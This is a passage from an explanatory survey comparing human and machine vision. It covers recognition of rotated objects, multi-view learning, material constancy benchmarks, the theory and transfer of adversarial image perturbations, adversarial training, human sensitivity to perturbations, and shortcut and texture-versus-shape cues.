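Cutting the viewing time from unlimited to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy by 8 percentage points on upright objects and 29 on turned ones. People therefore seem to need processing for turned objects that they mostly don't need for upright ones. The comparison is imperfect because, with unlimited time, people saw the two names from the start and had already seen the pictures once. The rise in accuracy from 69.8% to 88.4% between 40 and 150 milliseconds is better evidence, since only the viewing time differed.

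For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, signals in the visual system travel mainly forwards, from one area to the next. After that, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and noise shown after the picture is thought to disrupt this feedback. Feedback could help by grouping features or filling in missing ones. People might also need longer to gather enough evidence from noisy signals, which would not require feedback. More time also lets them move their eyes over the object, but exchanges with the brain areas that control eye movements probably begin too late to explain the gain seen by 150 milliseconds. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

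SWAG scored about as well as people did at 40 milliseconds, but the networks and people made different mistakes. All the networks took a turned stretcher for a matchstick, while most people recognised it even at 40 milliseconds. People tended to fail on a jellyfish with the outline of a lampshade, which the networks got right. These differences do not fit the idea, suggested by the similar scores, that the networks might resemble human vision without feedback.

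### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with 2026 models yet. However, recent networks score high on ObjectNet, where many objects lie on their sides, which suggests that recognition of rotated objects has improved a great deal since SWAG.

In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) compared the internal representations of seven image networks. They stored labelled patches of objects photographed from some angles, then used the most similar patches to label pictures from other angles. When they stored one angle instead of four, the average overlap with the correct outlines fell from 0.81 to 0.77 for DINOv3 and from 0.67 to 0.46 for TIPS, a network trained on captioned pictures. For all seven networks, overlap fell most in the first steps away from the stored angle. Part of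 that drop probably arises because, at the stored angle itself, the test compared pictures with themselves.

Other recent tests measure how well models reason about viewpoint. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) requires models to combine several views of a scene. GPT-4o solved 3% of its real-world items, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 60%. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model has to move a camera until it reproduces a target view. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, succeeded in 12% of tasks, while five people succeeded in 93% of a smaller set. Models can fail this task through poor planning as well as poor vision. The gap between people and models was much smaller in *Spatial-IQ* (2026), where people scored 46% on a test of mental rotation by 90 degrees and the best model, a version of Claude, scored 40%.

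Changes in camera angle also cause failures in robots that rely on a vision-language model to interpret images. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found such systems most vulnerable to changes in the camera's viewpoint and in the robot's starting position. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), camera changes in that test cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%. Systems with an extra camera on the robot's wrist were less affected. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that a method designed for unfamiliar angles raised success at switching off a lamp from 30% to 58%.

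### Learning from several views of one scene

SWAG's 3.6 billion photographs were mostly unrelated. A child sees far fewer scenes, but sees each from many positions and knows roughly how its own body has moved. Perhaps networks need this kind of experience rather than more pictures.

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a transformer trained on sets of pictures of the same scene. It learns to predict where each camera stood and how far away each visible point is, without built-in rules of geometry. It also estimates how reliable each predicted distance is, and the researchers used these estimates to test the model without further training.

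In the test, two pictures show one object from different angles and a third shows a different object, and the task is to find the odd one out. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs and cars, and others are abstract shapes. The researchers gave VGGT the pictures two at a time. If two pictures show the same object, many points in one should match points in the other, and VGGT's confidence should be high. The researchers took the picture with the lowest confidence across its pairs as the network's answer.

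On a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect performance scores 100%, VGGT averaged 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. DINOv2, which processes each picture separately, scored 28.5%. With three choices, these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% correct answers. People also did worse when VGGT's confidence was low, answering correctly on 63% of the trials in the lowest confidence group and 92.5% in the highest.

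VGGT gets its visual features from a copy of DINOv2, so the large difference must come from what happens after that stage. Training on several views could explain it, but VGGT also compares two pictures jointly, whereas the researchers compared DINOv2's outputs for each picture with a simple similarity score. That score may have missed useful information in the outputs. A cleaner test would train the same joint network once on several views of each scene and once on the same number of unrelated pictures.

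Bonnen and colleagues also tested three other networks trained on several views, and none reached human accuracy, so this kind of experience is not sufficient by itself. VGGT's experience is also not very similar to a child's. As they acknowledge, its training supplied camera positions in a fixed coordinate system and more direct information about distance than two eyes provide.

The result is good evidence that matching shapes at a human level does not require built-in knowledge about objects. It moderately supports the idea that the kind of experience matters more than the amount. It is weaker evidence about naming, because VGGT can match two pictures of the same chair without a label for chairs, and the study did not test whether such training would help a classifier recognise a canoe from below.

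### Matching a material under different light

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey on changes of light, but also the hardest to interpret. It asked 155 models questions about photographs and videos that test the human constancies described earlier. Average accuracy was 59% for colour, 58% for size and 72% for shape. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 12 points higher overall, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro exceeded 90%.

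The study gives no human scores for comparison, and its averages include many small, old models. The models may have scored higher on shape only because the shape questions were easier. A model could also answer some questions from general knowledge, such as that distant cars are not tiny, without correcting for distance in the picture. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the models have real constancy or have only learned regularities in their training data.

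*APPCON-BENCH* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) controlled the pictures more tightly. It used rendered objects in ten shapes, six kinds of natural lighting and 135 materials that differed in pattern, roughness and how metallic they were. In the basic task, the viewer sees a reference object and two candidates, and picks the candidate made of the same material. Both candidates differ from the reference either in lighting or in shape. Other versions add example pictures or a third candidate. The study collected seven answers to each question from people recruited online, and tested 12 open models. Qwen3.8-27B did best in these matching tasks.

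| Task | Change | People | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | Light | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| | Shape | 83.1% | 74.1% |
| Two candidates, extra examples | Light | 74.4% | 76.8% |
| | Shape | 80.1% | 72.3% |
| Three candidates, extra examples | Light | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| | Shape | 65.3% | 55.8% |

In all three tasks, the model does slightly better than people when the light changes, while people lead by a larger margin when the shape changes. One possible reason is that when only the light changes, the object's outline and bumps stay where they were, so a model can compare the pictures place by place. When the shape changes, it has to separate the highlights caused by the material from those caused by the new curves.

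The human scores are also modest for a task in which guessing gives 50%, which is consistent with people's weak gloss constancy. A model that matches them therefore does not have high constancy. Matching the human average also does not imply that a model's answers to other questions are stable. An earlier, smaller Qwen model was unstable in the exposure test by Jung and colleagues, even though changing the exposure only brightens or darkens the whole picture and does not move any shadows.

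## Perturbations computed to mislead

A random shift or change in exposure only sometimes makes a classifier err. Someone with access to the classifier's weights can compute which change to the pixels will most increase its error. Such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, can alter the label even when it is too faint for people to see.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the first ones for deep networks. They treated the search as an optimisation problem. Given a classifier *f*, a picture *x* with values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label *l*, the aim is to

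minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every value of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1.

The perturbation *r* is a list of changes, one for each pixel value, and ‖*r*‖ is its Euclidean norm. The exact minimum is usually too hard to compute, but an attacker can approximate it well using the gradient of the loss. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Engineers use the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights in training, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture step by step until the wrong label has the highest score.

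Szegedy and colleagues made every network they studied misclassify every picture they tried by adding a barely visible perturbation. They made AlexNet label a range of pictures "ostrich" with changes averaging 0.0065 per pixel value, equivalent to less than two steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Random changes are far less harmful. On handwritten digits, computed perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel value reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly.

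In most later experiments, researchers set a limit ε in advance, often 8/255, on how much each pixel value can change, then search within that limit for the change that raises the loss most. Robust accuracy is worst-case accuracy under perturbations within the limit. Without a mathematical guarantee, researchers can measure it only against the attacks they have tried, so a published figure may prove too high when someone finds a better attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, therefore accepts stronger attacks.

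### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Researchers had first suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Take a linear classifier with 150,528 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and lowers every other value by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01/255 to the score. Because all the contributions have the same sign, the score rises by

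150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the direction of each change is random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical movement of the score is then

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The aligned change has 388 times the effect of the random one, although a viewer could see neither. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it grows with picture size and does not depend on the size of the weights.

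Suppose the score is the lead of "cat" over "dog" in a classifier with only those two labels. A lead of 5 gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. The random change leaves the lead within a few hundredths of 5. An aligned change in the other direction reduces the lead to −0.9 and the probability of "cat" to 29%.

Deep networks contain non-linear functions, but engineers choose ones that are close to linear over wide ranges because they make the networks easier to train. If this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable, a single step computed as if a network were linear should mislead it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore changed every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient for that pixel. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a linear classifier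 that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.25 is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

Goodfellow and colleagues also increased ε gradually for one picture. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against an earlier idea of Szegedy and colleagues, that adversarial pictures occupy rare pockets of the space. Strongly non-linear units respond only near a particular point, like the stored views in the model of Bülthoff and colleagues. A network built from these units misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Such networks are not a general remedy, because they cope badly with ordinary variation.

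The linear calculation takes the weights as given. With weights of 0.0001, the same aligned change would move the score by only 0.059. The classifier's vulnerability to such changes depends on how large its leads are compared with the sum of its weights, and the calculation does not explain why training leaves that ratio so small.

### From errors in noise to errors nearby

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start from the error rate on noisy copies of a picture, which an experimenter can measure without knowing the classifier's weights. Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly but mislabels 1% of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every value. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat.

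Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part is a single normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 0.1. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the original picture. In general, for noise of standard deviation σ and an error rate μ, the distance is

*d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

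where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

A typical noisy copy is much further away, at 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8, the same distance a picture moved in the earlier example when it lost 20% of its brightness. Nearly all of this distance runs parallel to the boundary and does not affect the label. The nearest error, at a distance of 0.23, is 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Spread evenly over the picture, that distance is about 0.15 of one step per value.

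Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and searched for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The fit was looser in individual cases. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of copies with noise of 0.08 received the label "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found the boundary at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

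A low error rate in random noise guarantees little about how far away the nearest error is. By the formula, a classifier with a flat boundary keeps its nearest error at least 1 unit away only if its error rate under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 is at most Φ(−10), which is less than one in 10²³ and too low for any test set to confirm.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that does not require a flat boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of noisy copies, and μ is less than half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. The theorem holds for every classifier, but it limits the distance to an error from noisy pictures, not from clean ones.

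This argument helps explain adversarial perturbations. If a classifier sometimes fails on random noise, there will usually be a picture close to the original that it gets wrong, and a search can find it. Consistent with this, Ford and colleagues found that training on either noisy or adversarial pictures improved robustness to both, although each helped most with its own kind. The argument does not explain why networks make those errors in noise.

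### Networks that have learned nothing

Mathematicians have studied networks with random weights to separate whether the cause lies in what networks learn or in how engineers build them. Earlier proofs mostly covered networks in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a sharp result for convolutional networks.

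Their theorem concerns a network that assigns one of two labels, depending on whether its output is positive or negative. The network has a fixed number of layers, keeps every position from layer to layer, and has filters that wrap around at the edges. The number of filters must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The non-linear functions must be smooth, which excludes the common ReLU function (it sets negative values to zero) but allows smooth versions of it. The weights are random draws from a normal distribution, as they usually are before training.

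Under these conditions, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single step along the gradient changes the label with at least 95% probability. The step's length has an upper limit that depends on the number of layers and the non-linear function, but not on the size of the picture. A picture's norm grows with the square root of its number of values, so the step becomes a vanishing fraction of that norm as pictures get larger. No method could do much better, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of about this relative size.

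The proof establishes three facts, each with high probability. The output is at most some constant *a* in size. The gradient at the input has a length of at least *C*. Anywhere within a distance of 2*a*/*C*, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most *C*/3, so its length stays above 2*C*/3. Following it downhill for a distance of 2*a*/*C* therefore lowers the output by at least

(2*a*/*C*) × (2*C*/3) = 4*a*/3,

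which is more than *a*, so a positive output becomes negative. The same argument works uphill. A further step in the proof replaces the continuous path with a single jump.

The theorem covers networks with random weights, not trained ones. "Most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights, and training produces weights that such a draw would almost never produce. A random network also hasn't learned to classify anything correctly, so "adversarial" here means only that a tiny change flips the output. The result shows that the network's design creates the vulnerability before training begins. Training would then have to remove it, and nothing in ordinary training requires that.

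### Features that share directions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside trained networks. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and a feature, such as a property of the pictured object, often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories using a list of 512 numbers, which has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Networks fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because of the overlap, each active feature slightly raises or lowers the readings for others, which does little harm while few features are active at once.

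A layer with two numbers can hold three features if feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (−0.6, 0.8). The reading for a feature is the sum of the layer's numbers weighted by that feature's direction. Suppose a picture contains evidence of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, and an attacker adds 0.2 of evidence for C.

| Feature | Evidence before | Reading before | Evidence after | Reading after |
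|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

Adding evidence for C changes the network's answer from A to B, although the evidence for A and B is unchanged and A still has the most. If each feature had its own direction, the added evidence for C would not have changed the network's readings of A and B.

To test this idea, Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. They could therefore recompute the right answer after every perturbation. They trained small networks that had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than classes, for example 10 numbers for 30 classes. The networks were right more than 95% of the time.

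The usual search found perturbations in almost exactly the directions predicted from the overlaps. The agreement was between 0.92 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Fitting more classes into the same layer lowered robust accuracy. When the layer had as many numbers as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial perturbation.

The last result is less encouraging for photographs, because nobody knows a comparable rule for classifying them. In this task the right answer is itself a comparison of sums, so a large enough network can learn the rule exactly.

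The researchers then trained vision transformers on ordinary pictures and varied the size of the last layer before the labels. One perturbation that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects on other classes was 0.89 when the layer had two numbers, but 0.16 when it had ten. However, the two-number network, where the theory fitted best, labelled only 59% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-number network. Attacks also succeeded on the ten-number network, although the overlaps in its last layer explained little of the attacks' structure. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, had an effect similar to shrinking the layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that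 superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Why one perturbation misleads several networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one small digit network also misled others, although they had expected each network to have its own weak points, created by chance differences in training. Between two networks that differed only in size, the perturbations computed for one misled the other 6.6% of the time in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors in either. Goodfellow and colleagues found much higher rates with larger changes. When they combined twelve networks into one classifier, perturbations computed against a single member misled the combination on 87.9% of digits. An attacker can therefore mislead a classifier without seeing its weights, by training a similar network and computing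 perturbations against it.

Neither the noise argument nor the theorem about random weights explains why a perturbation computed for one network also misleads another. The noise argument gives the distance to the nearest error but not its direction. Two networks with independent random weights have almost unrelated gradients, so a perturbation computed for one should affect the other about as little as random noise does. The training data that the networks share is the natural place to look for an explanation.

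Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on similar data come to resemble the same linear classifier. An attack only needs to point roughly along the common weights, so it works on many networks and often produces the same wrong label. They tested this with images of digits computed to mislead a deep network. When a linear classifier also got such a digit wrong, it gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a strongly non-linear network.

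The superposition account is a more detailed version of the same idea. In the artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. Networks tend to keep features that occur together from interfering, so correlations in the data limit how the features can be arranged. With uncorrelated data, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. The rate was 33% when classes were correlated in pairs and 98% when correlations linked all the classes. This is good evidence that shared data can cause transfer, although in a very simple network. Another possible cause is that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same predictive patterns, including some that people cannot see.

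### Training on perturbed pictures

If ordinary training does not ask for robustness, engineers can change what training asks for. In adversarial training, they look for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ],

where the average runs over training pictures *x* with labels *y*, δ is the perturbation, and ‖δ‖ is here the maximum norm. The inner part finds the worst permitted perturbation of each picture for the current weights. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed pictures. As the weights change, old perturbations stop working, so the procedure has to compute new ones throughout training.

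Goodfellow and colleagues used a single gradient step for the inner part. On digits, this reduced the error rate under the same kind of attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%. That fits the linear calculation, in which random changes hardly move the score, so the network learns little from them.

Current versions take about ten smaller steps, and if a pixel value has changed by more than the limit, they reduce the change to the limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each round of training then takes about nine times as much computation. The training also needs far more pictures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million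 samples, about seven in eight of them generated by other models.

In 2024, that network raised the record for robust accuracy from about 71% to 73.71%, with each value allowed to change by up to 8/255. The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 93.68%, while the best ordinary classifiers are close to 100%, so robustness also lowered average accuracy by about six points.

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether more computation would close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes on varying numbers of pictures and fitted the formula

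loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as networks and datasets grow, but *E* remains. With training pictures of ideal quality, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The largest runs used something over 10²¹ operations, so this estimate extends the curve far beyond the data, and a better training method would change it.

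A limit of 90% might mean that some of the perturbed pictures no longer show what their labels say. To check, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 perturbed test pictures that had misled the record network. The people were right on about 64% of them, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because too few observers could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, including one of a horse, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

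| | All test pictures | Without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimate for people assumes they would have correctly classified all 7,371 pictures that the network got right. It also comes from perturbations computed to mislead the network rather than the people. With only three observers, all from the team, the close match between the human figure and the fitted limit may be partly luck. The finding that a limit of 8/255 allows real changes of content is more secure, because the pictures are so small that altering a few pixels can redraw an animal.

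The problem was still open in 2026. Ren, Du and colleagues note in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2026) that adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. They trained a network one layer at a time, keeping its internal representations of pictures close together within each class and apart between classes. This improved robustness without adversarial training, but the main tests used small networks, simple pictures and the weak single-step attack.

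### How far people ignore these changes

The usual definition of an adversarial perturbation assumes that the perturbation would not change a person's answer. Researchers accepted this assumption for several years before testing it.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess a machine's mistakes. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 computed patterns that AlexNet classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from the same set, and they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Other experiments used perturbed pictures. In one, people saw perturbed handwritten digits and had to say which wrong digit a machine had classified each one as. They agreed with the machine more often than chance on 73% of the pictures.

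These results do not show that the perturbations misled anyone. Five of the eight experiments used patterns with no right answer, and in the digit experiment the digit people saw was not one of the options. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. They attributed the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

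Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had already tested whether perturbations change what people report. They computed each perturbation to mislead ten networks at once, after giving each network a layer that imitates how the eye blurs a picture away from the centre of gaze. Pixel values could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, enough to be clearly visible. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns of noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

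Any visible pattern might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers also added the same perturbation upside down. The upside-down version changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, whereas the original version misled them 57 to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the original version, by 4 to 9 percentage points according to a later report of the experiment. When neither of the two labels was right, people were more likely than chance to choose the label that the perturbation favoured.

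Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people with unlimited time are not fooled, and suggested that feedback in the brain might protect them. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that even without a time limit, people misjudged cats and dogs on 13.5% of pictures with the original perturbations and 8.9% with the upside-down ones. They caution that such strong perturbations may simply cover up important parts of the animal.

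Veerabadran and colleagues therefore used much weaker perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps, and asked a more sensitive question. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, both versions showed an omelette, and people chose the more cat-like one. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. In other blocks of trials, the question named that other class. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner version could not lead people to choose the matching version for both questions.

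People chose the version that the networks predicted slightly more often than chance in all three experiments. In the last experiment, with perturbations of 2 steps, people chose it on 52% of trials, and a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If both either followed the perturbation or guessed, people followed it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. The effect on people is real but tiny, and it appears only when they cannot answer from the picture's actual content. People made few mistakes even at 16 steps when asked what a single picture showed.

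These perturbations came mainly from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed perturbations from adversarially trained networks, and these had a much larger effect on people. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had a Euclidean norm of up to 30, compared with 38.8 for dimming a picture by 20%. Neither random changes of that size nor perturbations computed from an ordinary network disturbed people's answers.

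With perturbations from the adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people named it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal at the same pixel distance had no such effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain the result. Changing people's answers at a given rate still required a perturbation about twice as strong as it did for a separately trained robust network.

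The experiment shows that whether people ignore a small pixel distance depends on the direction of the change, and that adversarial training brings a network's sensitive directions closer to people's. But these perturbations are visible. A norm of 30 averages about 20 steps per value, several times what participants in the study by Sen and colleagues needed to notice a noise-like pattern. Many of the altered pictures contain visible parts of the new animal, so a person who sees a cat where there used to be a dog may be describing the picture correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people are as easily misled as ordinary networks, which fail on changes that people either cannot see or dismiss as noise.

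## Which cues classifiers rely on

A perturbation computed for one network often misleads others, which suggests that networks trained on the same pictures learn to use the same cues. A cue is any property of an image that a classifier uses to choose a label, such as an object's outline, surface pattern or colour, or the background. Ordinary training does not favour the cues that people think should matter, because the loss falls whenever the classifier uses something that predicts the label.

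Suppose half of the training pictures show cows. Grass appears in 90% of the cow pictures and 10% of the others. An imperfect detector of cow outlines responds to 80% of the cow pictures and 20% of the others. If the two cues err independently, the classifier with the lowest loss multiplies the odds of "cow" by 9 when there is grass and divides them by 9 when there isn't. It does the same with a factor of 4 for the outline. If the picture shows a cow on a beach without grass and the outline detector responds, the odds are 4/9, a probability of 31%, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. But following the grass when the cues disagree makes it right on 90% of pictures from this source, compared with 80% if it used the outline alone.

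A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many cases. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

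A network can learn a shortcut even when the intended cue predicts the label perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, where all three rules still gave the right answer. Its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the label, which showed that it had learned the position rule.

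This network could easily learn to classify by position because it had a separate weight for every pixel. A single weighted sum is enough, with positive weights in the stars' corners and negative weights in the moons'. A convolutional network treats all positions alike, so it could not have learned this shortcut. Whether a network learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as the data.

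### Outline against surface

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) argued that convolutional networks recognise objects more by texture, such as fur or skin, than by shape. Many researchers had assumed that the networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The paper defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counts as bottle texture. One reason to suspect texture was that it is often enough to classify ImageNet pictures. A network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and ignores how they are arranged, has the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of the pictures, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

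To test the idea, the researchers made 1,280 mixed pictures, such as the cat with elephant skin. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks recognised separately. People answered by clicking on one of 16 icons. Many answers matched neither of the two objects in a picture. Among the answers that matched one of them, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17% and 43% of the time.

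Geirhos and colleagues then made texture useless as a cue by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the ResNet-50 design does not force a network to prefer texture. This network was also more accurate than an ordinarily trained one under almost every distortion tested, though not under blur. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training. Training on both sets and then again on the ordinary one raised accuracy to 76.7%.

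Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) ran a smaller test in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The top answer from VGG-19, a convolutional network, matched the shape in five pictures, the surface in four and neither in the other 31. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the shape and surface labels, the surface label was more probable in 23 pictures and the shape label in 17. The shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only three of the 20 animals. This is weak evidence that the network relied more on texture than on shape, and stronger evidence that it recognised little when shape and surface conflicted.

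Another experiment by Baker and colleagues tested which kind of shape networks use, starting with silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. A later paper, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, explains that the researchers scrambled the parts to destroy the overall shape while keeping many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers altered the local contours and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks used relations between nearby edges and had no access to global shape.

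### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the pictures mixing cats with elephant skin pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The added texture also brings in colours and pieces of outline, and it covers the background, so a picture contains more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

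Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 written names. The table gives accuracy as a share of the same observer's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

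| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned pictures | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. But by the team's measures, the fine shuffle was the stronger treatment. It left less than a fifth of the shape, while smoothing left about half of the texture. The team also acknowledges that shuffling adds false edges where the pieces meet. Comparing people and networks under the same treatment is safer. With smoothing, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, which fits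 the earlier claim that such networks depend on texture more than people do.

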